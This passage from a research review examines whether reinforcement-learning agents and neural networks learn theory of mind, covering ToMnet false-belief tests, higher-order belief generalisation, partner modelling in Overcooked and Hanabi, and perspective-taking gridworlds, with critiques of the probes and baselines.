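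Rabinowitz and colleagues then had ToMnet watch agents trained by reinforcement learning. Some were blind, some could see but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. On agents outside the training set, ToMnet's average loss for the next action (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true action) was 0.73, whereas a uniform guess over five actions would score 1.61. The loss was 0.86 with the character net alone, 0.98 with the mental state net alone, and 1.12 without either embedding.

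They also shuffled the embeddings between agents. Substituting another agent's character embedding raised the loss from 0.73 to 1.69, and substituting another agent's mental state embedding raised it to 1.20. This causal intervention shows that the prediction net uses both embeddings. But it is imprecise, because the mental state embedding has 32 numbers for every cell of a particular maze and may carry much besides beliefs.

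### Objects that move out of sight

To test for false beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues needed agents that could hold them, so they used agents that had a recurrent memory and saw only the five-by-five square of cells around them. Each maze measured 11 by 11 cells and contained walls, four coloured objects and a subgoal. An agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching the subgoal and another 1 for then consuming its preferred object. Consuming any of the four objects ended the episode.

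Each time an agent stepped on the subgoal, the four objects had a 10% chance of instantly swapping places at random. The agent often changed course if the swap happened inside its window, but a swap outside the window did not affect its hidden state or its next choice of action. It could then head back to where its preferred object had been, and correct itself later when it saw more of the maze.

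ToMnet trained on 40 such agents and was tested on 40 others. The test agents were less varied than 40 separately trained agents would be, because they came from ten networks, each in four versions with the object colours switched so that each version preferred a different object. ToMnet was given four past episodes of each agent and always had a view of the whole maze, including swaps that the agent missed.

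The first test was a staged Sally-Anne story. The experimenters forced an agent to walk past its preferred blue object and on to the subgoal, from where the way back to the object was to the left. They varied the length of the walk, so that at the subgoal the object's original place was sometimes in view and sometimes not. Then they measured how much a swap reduced the probability of going left:

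Δ = (*p*(left | no swap) − *p*(left | swap)) / *p*(left | no swap).

If an agent goes left 80% of the time without a swap and 20% of the time after one, Δ is 75%. For the real agents, Δ was large when the object's original place was at most two cells away and zero beyond that. ToMnet's predictions followed the same pattern.

The second test used ordinary episodes in which the agent had seen its preferred object on the way to the subgoal. Rabinowitz and colleagues compared the agent's action probabilities with and without a swap, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. ToMnet again predicted that nearby swaps would affect the agent more than distant ones. But it did not learn a sharp boundary at the edge of the agent's view, and it predicted some reaction to swaps the agent could not have seen. It also correctly predicted that the agent would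 adjust its path later.

Even a ToMnet that had never seen a swap made predictions that showed qualitatively the same pattern in the test. It had trained on the same agents in mazes where the objects stayed put, so it had no examples of agents going back to the wrong place after a swap. It presumably learned from agents' ignorance instead, because an agent's path doesn't depend on objects it hasn't yet seen. Rabinowitz and colleagues concluded that a theory of mind that represents beliefs can arise simply from observing competent agents with a limited view.

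### Is distance enough?

That conclusion may be too strong. The agent sees only a square centred on itself, so it sees the swap exactly when the swap happens within two cells. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* describes the experiment as varying the distance between the agent and the target object. A network could therefore reproduce the pattern by learning that only nearby changes affect what an agent does. Aru and colleagues suspected this kind of positional shortcut in agents trained on perspective taking.

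The soft boundary fits that rule, since a network that relies on distance might well let the effect fade gradually. The result without swaps also fits. If distant objects usually have little influence on an agent's next step, a network trained on next steps will learn to give them little weight, whatever the agent has seen.

The measures don't rule it out either, because both record only how much a prediction *changes* when objects swap. Suppose a network gives "left" a probability of 30% whatever happens far away. Its Δ for an unseen swap is zero, the same as the agent's, even though it hasn't predicted that the agent will return to the old location. A direct test would compare the probabilities the network gives to the old and new locations.

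The best reply to the objection comes from another of Rabinowitz and colleagues' experiments, in which ToMnet trained on a mixture of agents with different fields of view. An agent with a three-by-three window sees one cell in each direction and an agent with a nine-by-nine window sees four, so only the second can see a swap three cells away. Nobody told ToMnet which agent had which window, so it had to infer this from past episodes. Its predictions differed between the two kinds of agent in the right way, which no single distance rule for all agents could achieve.

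A rule with a separate distance for each agent could account for the ToMnet results. A network that followed such a rule would represent something about what each agent can see, which is more than a crude shortcut. But it would not need to represent what the agent believes, which also depends on what the agent saw earlier. For instance, an agent might watch the objects swap right beside it and then walk away until they are out of view. Belief tracking would predict that the agent heads for the new location, but a rule about current visibility would not. The ToMnet tests never included this case, because the swap always happened just as the agent reached the subgoal and the prediction came immediately afterwards.

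A replication in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) was more critical. Its network, ToMnet-N, predicted trajectories accurately in a Sally-Anne test, but the replicators attributed this mainly to patterns in the training data, about 10% of which consisted of false-belief scenarios. If those patterns are examples of false belief, the original result without swaps is evidence against this explanation, since ToMnet was accurate without them, but it is not evidence against a distance rule.

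### Getting the network to report beliefs

The version of ToMnet described so far can predict only behaviour, so it misses beliefs that don't show in what an agent does, such as where the agent thinks an object is when it has no interest in that object. Rabinowitz and colleagues therefore added a separate belief read-out.

The observed agents first learned to report their beliefs about where each object was. At every step, an agent gave a probability for each of the 121 cells, plus one for the possibility that the object was absent. Training compared these reports with the true locations. When an object moved without the agent seeing it, the agent's best report was usually the old location. The reports were computed from the same hidden state as the agent's actions, but they didn't affect those actions. The part of the network that produced them worked much like a probe, except that it was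 trained together with the agent, so its training could change the hidden state.

Rabinowitz and colleagues then added an output to ToMnet and trained it to match these reports, still giving the network only the agent's movements and the maze. ToMnet learned to predict that a swap changes an agent's belief only if the agent sees it, and that agents with larger windows update their beliefs over longer distances. When the researchers limited how much information the character embedding could hold, it clearly separated blind agents and agents with three-by-three windows from the rest, but hardly distinguished seven-by-seven windows from nine-by-nine ones, which produce similar behaviour.

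The read-out needed supervision because learning to predict behaviour does not teach a network to express a belief as a location on a map. Rabinowitz and colleagues therefore trained it on the agents' own reports of their beliefs. They acknowledged that this would not scale to the real world, where people rarely get such direct access to what others believe and could not train a separate output for every possible belief. Because it relied on labelled beliefs, the read-out also does not count as self-taught theory of mind.

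The original ToMnet, which predicts only behaviour, had no such labels. But it could see the whole maze, so it never had to work out what another agent knew that ToMnet itself did not. It also never acted or earned a reward. In training, it received the correct answer after each prediction and was penalised for every mistake, including mistakes about differences between agents that a player could safely ignore.

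ToMnet also trained on 32 million examples, in two million batches of 16. According to *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind*, Jara-Ettinger pointed out that the network needed this much data to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old. To see as many examples by that age, an infant would need about 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day. The comparison is rough, because infants don't start from random weights, but it suggests that ToMnet is a poor model of how children learn.

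### Using one's own beliefs as labels

An agent can access its own beliefs, and Bianco, Rigato and colleagues (2024), in *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation*, used these in place of the labels that ToMnet needed. Their agent searches for a target on an 11-by-11 grid with a five-by-five field of view, while a planner tracks how likely the target is to be in each place. A second network watches the agent's own movements and learns to predict the target, the next action, the next position and the planner's beliefs. It can then apply what it has learned to other agents. The method assumes that agents who behave alike have similar beliefs, but it still worked, slightly less well, for actors whose bodies and abilities differed from the observer's.

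Bianco and colleagues compared this network with an otherwise identical one that didn't learn to predict beliefs. Each network had to pick out the actor's target among three identical distractors, so chance was 25%. Learning to predict beliefs raised accuracy over the whole test set by at most about 1.9 percentage points, from 67.57% to 69.45% after 750 training trajectories.

The gain was larger when the actor could not see its target. After 450 trajectories, the network that learned beliefs scored 58.17% and the other 51.11%, a difference of about 7 points. This makes sense because the belief label is redundant with the target label when the actor sees its target. The benefit again shrank with more data. Bianco and colleagues suggest that learning beliefs mainly acts as regularisation, which stops the network from memorising a small training set. So explicit belief labels may speed up learning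 without being essential to it.

An agent that learns by observing itself doesn't need to look inside other agents, but the designers still built the belief labels into the planner. The actors also mostly didn't know where the target was, which is a weaker condition than having a false belief about it.

### From first-order to second-order beliefs

ToMnet and the self-observation model deal only with first-order beliefs. In *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*, Wang and Wang (2025) asked whether a network that has learned about first-order beliefs can handle higher-order ones without further training. They trained a language model of about 373 million parameters from scratch on more than a million artificial Sally-Anne stories. In each story, several characters enter a room, and each may move an object to another container before leaving. The training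 questions were only about where one character thinks the object is, and the network learned to answer nearly all of them correctly.

The test questions asked where character A thinks character B thinks the object is. There were three containers, so a random guess would be right one time in three. The network scored 1.68 to 2.36 times that rate, or 56% to 79%, depending on how complex the stories were. It scored 1.37 to 2.08 times chance on third-order questions. Wang and Wang concluded that neural networks can generalise spontaneously to higher-order theory of mind.

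One in three is too low a baseline, however. Under Wang and Wang's rule, the correct answer is where B thinks the object is if A was still in the room when B left. Otherwise, it is where A thinks the object is. A network that ignores B and answers only the first-order question about A is therefore right in every case of the second kind, and by luck in a third of the others.

With *n* characters and *m* pairs in which one saw the other leave, a random question falls under the first case with probability *m* / (*n*(*n* − 1)). The accuracy of always answering for A is then

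1 − (2/3) × *m* / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

With four characters and four such pairs, this is 1 − (2/3)(4/12), or about 78%.

| Characters | Pairs in which one saw the other leave | Network | Always answer for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 79% | 78% |
| 5 | 7 | 70% | 77% |
| 5 | 8 | 62% | 73% |
| 6 | 7 | 66% | 84% |
| 6 | 8 | 62% | 82% |
| 6 | 9 | 56% | 80% |

The shortcut does about as well as the network in the simplest stories and better in all the others. Picking A or B at random and answering for that character would be right two-thirds of the time, which is better than the network did in four of the six settings. The network cannot have been using the first shortcut consistently, or it would have scored higher. But it could have earned its scores without any grasp of second-order beliefs.

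Wang and Wang's results with four containers instead of three suggest the same thing. The network's second-order accuracy hardly changed, although chance fell to 25%. A network that always chose between A's and B's containers would show a similarly small drop, from 67% to 63%. Larger models did better. Accuracy on second- and third-order questions levelled off above 80% at about a billion parameters, but the shortcut achieves about the same accuracy on second-order questions. A more convincing test would include only questions where A saw B leave and the two have different beliefs.

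### When the observers also act

Rabinowitz and colleagues wrote that an important next step was to put ToMnet inside agents that have their own tasks. *Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Neubig and Bisk, 2022) introduced SymmToM, a game in which every agent watches the others and also moves, listens and speaks. Each agent starts with some pieces of information and earns reward by collecting the rest and by telling others things they don't know. An agent that has every piece can go to its base to collect a bonus, and it then forgets what it learned from others and starts again.

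The agents see the whole board but hear only those in neighbouring cells. If an agent sees two others meet out of earshot, it has to guess what one told the other. A good guess lets it avoid telling them what they already know.

Sclar and colleagues gave some agents a table of who knows what. They wrote the rules for updating it themselves. For example, everyone within earshot of a speaker now knows what the speaker said. For conversations out of earshot, a conservative version assumes that nobody shared anything, while a greedy version assumes that each speaker shared the piece that the fewest listeners knew. A third version learned to estimate what others had said but brought no improvement. For comparison, an oracle agent received the true table. The average rewards per agent with four agents on a six-by-six board were:

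| Agent | 4 pieces | 8 pieces | 12 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 34 | 22 | 13 |
| Recurrent memory | 30 | 20 | 16 |
| Conservative table | 40 | 31 | 25 |
| Greedy table | 34 | 30 | 26 |
| Oracle | 70 | 47 | 32 |
| Hand-written strategy | 60 | 74 | 74 |

Keeping track of what others know helped. Across all the settings Sclar and colleagues tried, the best agent with a table earned 42% more on average than the recurrent agent. With four pieces, the oracle earned much more still, which shows how much more an agent could gain from knowing what the others know. With twelve pieces, though, even the oracle earned less than half as much as the hand-written strategy. Since the oracle already knew what the others knew, the agents must also have had trouble learning where to go and what to say.

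Of these agents, the recurrent one is closest to an agent that could teach itself theory of mind, because it had a memory and a reward but no table. It averaged about 24 points across all twelve settings, compared with 23 for the agent without memory. The policy networks had only two layers of 64 units and trained for 60,000 episodes, so this result is weak evidence about what larger agents could learn from reward.

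Sclar and colleagues also staged situations to test what the agents inferred about each other. Most agents failed two tests, one of remembering what they had heard and one of inferring an exchange they had not heard. The oracle never passed either test, even though it received everyone's knowledge as an input, so failing them is no evidence that an agent lacked theory of mind. The agents did much better on a test of second-order theory of mind, passing between 69% and 76% of the time. But the agent without memory passed 74% of the time, so passing cannot have required a record of what anyone had learned earlier.

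## Does cooperation produce models of the partner that nobody asked for?

The recurrent agent in SymmToM gained almost nothing from its memory, but a similar agent did better in a cooking game. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary recurrent network to make soup with a wide range of partners. The network had no component for modelling others, no extra prediction task and no labels describing its partners, but after training the researchers could read from its hidden state how fast its current partner was at each job.

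### Cooking with strangers

In the game Overcooked-AI, two agents share a small kitchen. They put onions in a pot to cook, ladle the soup into a bowl and deliver it, and both earn the same reward for each delivery. Mon-Williams and colleagues divided the work into two subtasks, preparing ingredients and serving soup. Each partner had one network for each subtask. The researchers trained these networks in advance and then froze them, so partners differed only in speed.

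A partner's speed at a subtask depended on its cooldown, the number of steps it had to wait between actions. Each cooldown was 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 in training, which makes 36 kinds of partner, and 0, 2, 3, 8 or 10 in the tests. Mon-Williams and colleagues describe the test partners as new to the learner, although 2 and 3 appear in both lists. The learner's own cooldown was always 2.

The learner could not observe its partner's cooldowns, but it had an extra action that set which subtask the partner worked on. A simplified example shows why this made it useful to know the partner's speed at each subtask. Suppose each subtask takes ten actions per soup and cooking takes no time. A partner with a cooldown of 1 for ingredients and 9 for serving acts every 2 steps on ingredients and every 10 steps on serving. The learner acts every 3 steps on either subtask.

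If the partner prepares and the learner serves, the partner needs 20 steps per soup and the learner needs 30. They work in parallel, so they finish a soup every 30 steps, or about 13 in a 400-step episode. If they swap jobs, the partner takes 100 steps to serve each soup, so they finish about 4. A learner that assigned the jobs at random would average fewer than 9.

Mon-Williams and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent would learn about its partner without being explicitly trained to. Apart from early bonuses for putting onions in the pot and starting to cook, they rewarded the learner only for delivering soup. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) takes a more explicit approach in the same game, using labels supplied by the environment to train a separate network to recognise a partner's intentions, such as picking up an onion from the pile.

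They compared their agent with three others. One had no memory, one was recurrent but trained with a single unchanging partner, and one was recurrent and met the full range of partners but could not assign their subtasks. Across five kitchen layouts, the main agent earned more reward than both the memoryless agent and the single-partner agent. It also divided the work better, as measured by how closely the time its partners spent on a subtask matched their relative speeds.

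These scores may slightly overstate the method's typical performance, because Mon-Williams and colleagues ran the training five times for each layout and kept the agent with the highest reward. The results therefore show what this kind of training can produce, but not how reliably it does so.

### Reading the partner's speed from memory

To find out what the agents remembered, Mon-Williams and colleagues recorded the hidden states of the three recurrent agents as they worked with 46 partners in the five layouts, for 20 episodes each. They averaged the hidden states from the start of an episode up to step *t*, then trained linear probes on these averages to predict the partner's speed at each of the two subtasks.

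At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than a probe trained on random numbers, as expected, since the agent hadn't yet seen its partner do anything. Accuracy then rose for all three agents, and was highest for the main agent and lowest for the agent that could not assign subtasks.

Accuracy rose even for the single-partner agent, whose training never required it to tell partners apart. A recurrent network keeps some trace of recent events, and events in the kitchen differ when the partner is slow, so a probe may find information about the partner in almost any network with a memory. Random numbers are therefore too weak a baseline, and a recurrent network with untrained weights, given the same observations, would be a stricter one. The gap between the main agent and the others is better evidence of a learned partner model.

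The probes' test data also limit what their accuracy can show. For each partner, 16 of the 20 episodes were used to train the probes and 4 to test them, so every partner in the test data had also appeared in training. The probes may have picked up a general scale of speed in the hidden state, or learned to recognise each partner by its particular traces. Testing them on partners left out of training would distinguish these possibilities. The agent's success with new partners does suggest that it had learned something general.

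The hidden state also reflects the agent's own decisions, which makes probe results harder to interpret. If the agent has kept its partner on ingredients for most of the episode, it has probably found that the partner is faster at that subtask, and a probe could predict the partner's speed from the assignment alone. The agent would still have needed to tell partners apart to assign them correctly, but the probe might be decoding the agent's plan for the partner instead of a description of the partner.

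Mon-Williams and colleagues did not alter the agent's hidden state to see whether its subtask assignments changed. They propose a related experiment for future work, in which the agent starts an episode with the final hidden state from an earlier episode with the same partner. If that state contains a usable model of the partner, the agent should adapt faster. Using a hidden state from an episode with a partner who had the opposite strengths would be even more informative. The agent should then first assign the wrong subtask and correct itself as it watches the new partner.

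### Why influence matters

Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that partner modelling develops when the agent can control who does what. This fits the argument that reward teaches an agent to tell partner types apart only if they call for different actions. In the soup example, if the partner can only serve, the learner should prepare ingredients whether the partner is fast or slow. The learner might still help a very slow partner serve, but it can often see from the soup waiting in the pot that help is needed, without remembering anything about the partner.

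The learner's speed had a similar effect. When Mon-Williams and colleagues gave the learner a cooldown below 2, it settled on a policy that did not depend on the partner's traits. In the example, a learner that acts on every step can make a soup alone in 20 steps, one for each action. A strict division of labour with the same partner is no faster, because the partner needs 20 steps to prepare the ingredients. A learner this fast therefore gains little from knowing how good its partner is.

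But the agent without influence also had less evidence. An agent that assigns subtasks can have its partner try both and compare the speeds. The agent without influence saw its partner change subtasks only once, apparently halfway through each test episode. Until then it had no direct evidence of one of the two speeds, so a probe was unlikely to find that speed in its memory, even if knowing it would have been useful.

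This may also explain why the single-partner agent's memory contained more about partners' speeds than the memory of the agent without influence, even though the latter had met the full range of partners. The single-partner agent could assign subtasks, so it could expose its partner's speed at both subtasks. A fairer comparison would show an agent without influence the same sequences of assignments the main agent chose. Any remaining difference would be due to the incentive.

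### A change of partner, and a partner out of sight

In a second experiment, the partner could change during an episode. In training, each 600-step episode had a 50% chance of one change somewhere in the middle. In tests on three layouts, the partner was fast at ingredients and slow at serving for 300 steps, and then a partner with the opposite strengths replaced it, with no reset of the agent's memory.

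The rate of soup delivery recovered after the agent's partner changed. Before the change, the agent had its partner work mostly on ingredients, and afterwards mostly on serving. On a two-dimensional map, the agent's hidden states also moved from the region typical of the first kind of partner to that of the second. So the agent's memory can change when its partner does. However, the agent had practised on episodes in which the partner changed, and the experiment does not show that an agent without such practice would recover.

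In the third experiment, the agent could perceive only its own position, the direction it faced and what it was holding, so it never saw its partner. The partner worked only on ingredients, and its competence depended on how often it acted at random. The six test partners did so 0%, 5%, 10%, 90%, 95% or 100% of the time, so three were good helpers and three were nearly useless. The agent trained with varied partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for the version trained with a single partner and 1.08 for the version without memory.

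Mon-Williams and colleagues say that partner modelling also emerged in these blind agents and that the agents have internal representations of their partners. But they measured only the agents' performance, which other abilities could explain, and neither their results nor their appendix describes a probe of the agents' memory. A blind agent without memory can't keep track of what it has already put in the pot, so it would struggle to cook even alone. Training with varied partners could also teach an agent a routine that works with anyone, such as trying to add an onion and serving if the pot is full. That routine would beat a specialist without estimating how competent the partner is.

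The experiments with sighted agents are better evidence, but those agents represented their partners' skill. The partners' networks had no memory, so a partner acted only on what it currently observed and could not hold an outdated belief. The learner therefore had no false beliefs to track, and its partners were not learning about it in return. Mon-Williams and colleagues note that they used only one game and studied fairly simple representations. They leave open whether such an agent could come to represent how others perceive it.

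### Which landmark will a teammate take?

An earlier experiment, reported in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (Matiisen, Labash and colleagues, 2018), tested whether agents model their partners' goals, rather than their skill. The researchers trained three agents to cover three landmarks on a plane without colliding. The shared reward was highest when each landmark had an agent close to it. Each agent saw the positions of the landmarks and the other agents, but not where the others meant to go, and none had a memory. The researchers then trained linear probes to predict, at each step, which landmark each agent would be covering at the end of the episode.

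The probes identified a teammate's final landmark 50% to 70% of the time from the first hidden layer of an agent's network, compared with 33% by chance. They were less accurate on the raw observations and on the second hidden layer. The first layer gets all its information from the observations, so it must transform them in a way that makes teammates' destinations easier for the probes to extract. Matiisen and colleagues concluded that the agents learn to model each other's intentions.

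Chance may be the wrong comparison here too. If the three agents end up at three different landmarks, an agent that knows its own destination can rule it out for both teammates. A probe that read only the agent's own plan could therefore reach 50% accuracy by guessing between the other two. The real figure would be lower, because the agents did not always spread out and the probes could not read an agent's own destination perfectly. The probes also beat chance at the very first step, before any teammate had moved. That early success cannot come from interpreting behaviour, and perhaps reflects which landmark each teammate started closest to.

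The second hidden layer offers some evidence against this objection. It is closer to the agent's choice of action, so it should contain at least as much information about the agent's own plan, yet it contained less about the teammates. So the agents probably represented something about where their teammates were likely to go. Matiisen and colleagues accept that this may fall far short of reading intentions, but regard it as a necessary building block.

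Matiisen and colleagues had to shuffle the order of the agents before each training episode to get a meaningful result. Under the standard method, each agent developed a favourite landmark. In one run, agent 3 took landmark 3 in 99% of the episodes in which the team covered all three landmarks. Its teammates did not need to work out where it was going, and a probe could score well by always giving the same answer. With shuffling, no agent could rely on a particular teammate's habits.

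To test how much the unshuffled agents relied on these habits, each was paired with two simple strangers that always went straight to fixed landmarks, so the agent only had to cover the third. The table gives the share of episodes in the same run in which the team covered all three landmarks.

| | Landmark 1 free | Landmark 2 free | Landmark 3 free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 65% | 42% | 3% |
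| Agent 2 | 28% | 75% | 2% |
| Agent 3 | 5% | 2% | 78% |

With their usual teammates, the agents succeeded in 48% of episodes. With the strangers, their nine success rates averaged 33%, but success depended almost entirely on whether the free landmark was one the agent already tended to choose. An agent that predicted where the strangers were heading would have gone to the free landmark, but these agents mostly went to their usual landmarks whether or not they were free.

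The shuffled agents did equally well with teammates and strangers. Training several alternative agents for each position also increases the variety of partners, but it did not close the gap. Perhaps the alternatives for a given position could still settle on the same landmark.

### What a hint means in Hanabi

Favourite landmarks are a private convention, and conventions matter even more in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the game as a test for AI because it emphasises reasoning about others' beliefs and intentions.

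The deck has 50 cards in five colours, with ranks from 1 to 5. The team scores a point for each card it plays in the right order within its colour, up to 25. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one or give a hint. A hint names a colour or a rank and identifies every matching card in one teammate's hand. Each hint uses one of eight tokens, which can be recovered only slowly, so the team can give at most 29 hints in a game. That is too few to tell players both the colour and the rank of every card they need to play.

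Players therefore have to infer more from a hint than its literal meaning. Suppose nobody has played a red card yet, and A tells B, "This card is red." B doesn't know the card's rank. But A can see the card, knows that B can't, and has spent a token on the hint. A would have little reason to do that unless A expected B to conclude that the card is playable, so B plays it, and it turns out to be the red 1. To interpret the hint this way, B has to consider what A believes B will believe, which is a second-order belief.

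Bard and colleagues also describe a more elaborate move that human players call the finesse. C holds a red 2, which is not playable until someone plays the red 1. A tells C, "This card is a 2." A white 2 would be playable, so C wrongly infers that the card is white. B, who plays before C, sees that C is about to make a mistake and wonders why A would cause it. The only sensible explanation is that B holds the red 1 and A expects B to play it first. B plays its newest card, which is the red 1, and this makes C's red 2 playable.

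For B, this is a false-belief test that arises in ordinary play. C believes its card is white, B knows it is red, and B must predict what C will do. B must also work out what A expected B to infer. But a team could get the same result with a fixed rule, such as "if the hint just given would make the next player misplay, play your newest card." When agents learn such a rule together, a high score does not show whether they represent beliefs.

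### Private codes and strangers

Agents trained in self-play can go further and use hints as an arbitrary code. Suppose that, in a simplified version of the game, each of five colour hints tells a teammate which of five card positions to play, whatever colours the cards are. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to match colours to positions, and all work equally well if both players use the same one. Two agents that trained together use the same one, so they understand every hint.

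In cross-play, researchers pair agents from separate training runs. If two such agents had picked their codes at random, they would agree on the meaning of any given hint one time in five, so the cross-play score in this toy game is 20%, compared with 100% in self-play. Neither score measures how well the agents understand each other's minds, because the agents don't need to think about why their partner gave a hint.

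Bard and colleagues found much the same problem in the full game. The learning methods they tested played reasonably well in self-play, though generally below the best hand-written programs. But these methods tended to learn policies that were very unreliable with unfamiliar teammates. Humans, by contrast, cope well without agreeing on anything beforehand. Even beginners point out playable cards in their first game and expect others to understand why.

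Bard and colleagues explain that an equilibrium policy doesn't guarantee good results in a cooperative game, because a policy is only as good as its fit with the partner's. In one equilibrium, players give no informative hints and ignore any they receive. No player can improve the result by changing strategy alone, so learning agents may find it hard to escape this equilibrium.

In *Theory of Mind for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Hanabi*, Fuchs, Chadwick and colleagues (2021) gave an agent two extra inputs, a calculated estimate of its own cards and an estimate of what each teammate believed about theirs. These inputs alone did not improve on the baseline. The agent did better only when it also earned a bonus for bringing its teammates' estimated beliefs closer to the truth, with a gain of about two points in five-player games. Fuchs and colleagues tested it only in self-play, so its hints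 may have relied on private conventions as much as those of other self-play agents.

The main remedy is to make private conventions useless during training. Varying the partners works if they differ in ways that matter, as their speeds did in Overcooked. Shuffling the agents worked for the landmark task. In Hanabi, each player could be given a different random naming of the colours. A code such as "red means play your first card" would then fail, because one player's red might be the other's blue. A hint would still show which cards share a colour, and a stranger would understand that too.

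Such training removes one easy alternative to modelling the partner, but agents may still learn a convention shared by the whole training population instead of inferring a partner's beliefs.

### What happens when partner-related units are disabled

The probes so far don't show whether agents use what researchers find in their networks. Interventions that could settle this are still uncommon. In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) call interpretability in this field "anecdotal". They recommend using methods developed for other networks, including activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run into another, and steering, which pushes activity in a chosen direction.

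Some of the clearest interventions come from neuroscience. Weizhe Hong's laboratory at UCLA, working with Jonathan Kao, compared the brains of interacting mice with the networks of artificial agents. In *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (Zhang, Phi and colleagues, 2025), a chaser agent earned reward for colliding with an explorer agent, which earned reward for reaching new cells in their environment. Each agent had a recurrent network and saw only part of that environment.

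Zhang and colleagues looked for patterns of activity that rose and fell together in the two agents' networks, as they had found in pairs of mice. These shared patterns appeared as the agents learned to interact. Disrupting the parts of the networks that contributed to them substantially reduced the agents' social actions. UCLA Health's *Study reveals how mice and AI learn to cooperate* describes the "shared neural spaces" of mice and AI systems as remarkably similar.

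But two brains can show shared activity without either modeling the other, just as two thermometers in one room rise and fall together because both respond to the same temperature. In the mice, Zhang and colleagues could partly rule out this kind of explanation, because some of the shared activity reflected movements of the partner that the mouse itself did not match. The mouse's brain was therefore registering what the other mouse did, but the result doesn't show whether the mouse represented what the other wanted or believed.

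A later study from the same laboratory used a task closer to Overcooked. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, trained pairs of mice to poke their noses into separate ports at nearly the same time, eventually within 0.75 seconds of each other, to earn water. About three-quarters of the pairs learned to do this more often than chance. The mice did worse when an opaque divider hid the partner, so they were relying on more than timing. One brain region, the anterior cingulate cortex, registered the partner's position. Silencing neurons there for one second before a poke made success less likely, but the same silencing after a poke had no effect on the next trial.

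The artificial version was an eight-by-eight grid with a barrier down the middle. Each of two recurrent agents had to reach its own port within two steps of the other. The ports moved after every success, so a fixed route would not work. The agents learned to wait when their partner was still far from its port. They first trained in fixed pairs. After more training with rotating partners, they could also cooperate with agents they had never met.

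Jiang and colleagues then looked for units in the agents' networks that tracked the two decisions the task requires. "Hold" units were more active when the agent was close to its port and its partner was far away, and "proceed" units were more active when both were close. Both kinds were more common after cooperative training than after training in which each agent earned its reward alone.

Disabling either the proceed units or the hold units sharply reduced the number of successful trials. Without the proceed units, the agents poked 73% less often. Without the hold units, they poked about as often as before but missed more, because they no longer waited for their partner. Disabling random units had little effect, whether they matched the proceed or hold units in number or in share of the network's activity.

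This is causal evidence that reward alone can produce units that track a partner, and that an agent uses them to decide what to do. The result for the hold units is more convincing, because removing them impaired a specific social decision without making the agent less active overall. The proceed units may simply have driven the agent to poke. Both kinds of unit also carried information about the agent's own position, so disabling them removed more than information about the partner. A better test would increase the hold units' activity while the partner stood ready at its port and check whether the agent still waited.

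Even then, the agents would be using their partner's location, not its beliefs. Each agent's network received both agents' coordinates at every step, so neither agent had to remember or infer where the other was, and neither could hold an outdated belief about the other's position.

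## Does competition teach perspective taking, or a shortcut that looks like it?

The agents that learned to reach their ports together only needed to know where their partner was. An animal competing for food also benefits from knowing what its rival can see, because food the rival hasn't noticed is safer to take. *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (Hare, Call and colleagues, 2000) tested whether chimpanzees take account of what a rival can see when they compete for food.

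Hare and colleagues let a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee compete for two pieces of food. The dominant got nearly all the food it could easily see and reach. But the subordinate often got food when it had the better view, for example when a barrier hid one piece from the dominant. The researchers also gave the subordinate a head start, so it had to choose before it could react to the dominant's movements.

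The researchers used a contest because most laboratory experiments with negative results had required chimpanzees to communicate cooperatively with humans, for instance by interpreting a pointing gesture, while many of the promising observations from the wild involved competition (Kaminski, Call and Tomasello, 2008). The chimpanzees already had years of experience with one another, so they did not have to learn anything from the contest, whereas artificial agents in the same situation have had to learn from the contest itself.

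### Training an agent to take unseen food

*Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* turned the experiment into a gridworld. A subordinate agent starts at the left edge of the board, and a dominant agent and one piece of food appear at random in a five-by-five area. Both agents have a 180-degree field of view, so the dominant agent sees everything that isn't behind it. The subordinate gets a reward of 1,000 for eating food that the dominant agent can't see and loses 1,000 if the dominant agent can see the food. It also loses 0.1 for each step. The episode ends when the subordinate eats the food or after 100 steps.

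Only the subordinate learns. The dominant doesn't have to punish the subordinate, because the penalty is built into the subordinate's reward and depends only on where the dominant stands and which way it faces. The game therefore tests whether an agent can learn to respond to what a rival can see, but not whether two learning rivals would push each other to develop this ability, as they might in hide-and-seek or XLand.

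Labash and colleagues trained the subordinate, a recurrent network, for 20 million steps. They compared egocentric vision, which shows everything relative to the agent's position and heading, with allocentric vision, which works like a fixed map. Actions could also be egocentric ("move forward") or allocentric ("move north"). Of the four combinations, the agent with egocentric vision and actions did best. Across all possible starting arrangements, it took unseen food in 93.38% of cases and avoided seen food in 99.3%. The agent with the worst combination took unseen food in 32.59% of cases.

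The avoidance score is less impressive than it looks, because an agent that got lost and never reached the food would score 100%. But that agent would score 0% on unseen food, while an agent that always ate would score 0% on avoidance and 100% on unseen food. An agent can do well on both measures only if it distinguishes the two situations.

Labash and colleagues also trained a linear probe on each layer of the networks to detect whether the dominant could see the food. The probes worked reliably for three of the four combinations. Their accuracy rose through the layers, peaked around the recurrent layer and fell slightly near the output. So the networks took positions and orientations as input and made it progressively easier to read out whether the dominant could see the food.

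But in this game "the dominant sees the food" and "I should leave the food alone" are always true together. A probe that detects one also detects the other, so it can't show whether the network represents what the dominant sees or only its own decision about the food.

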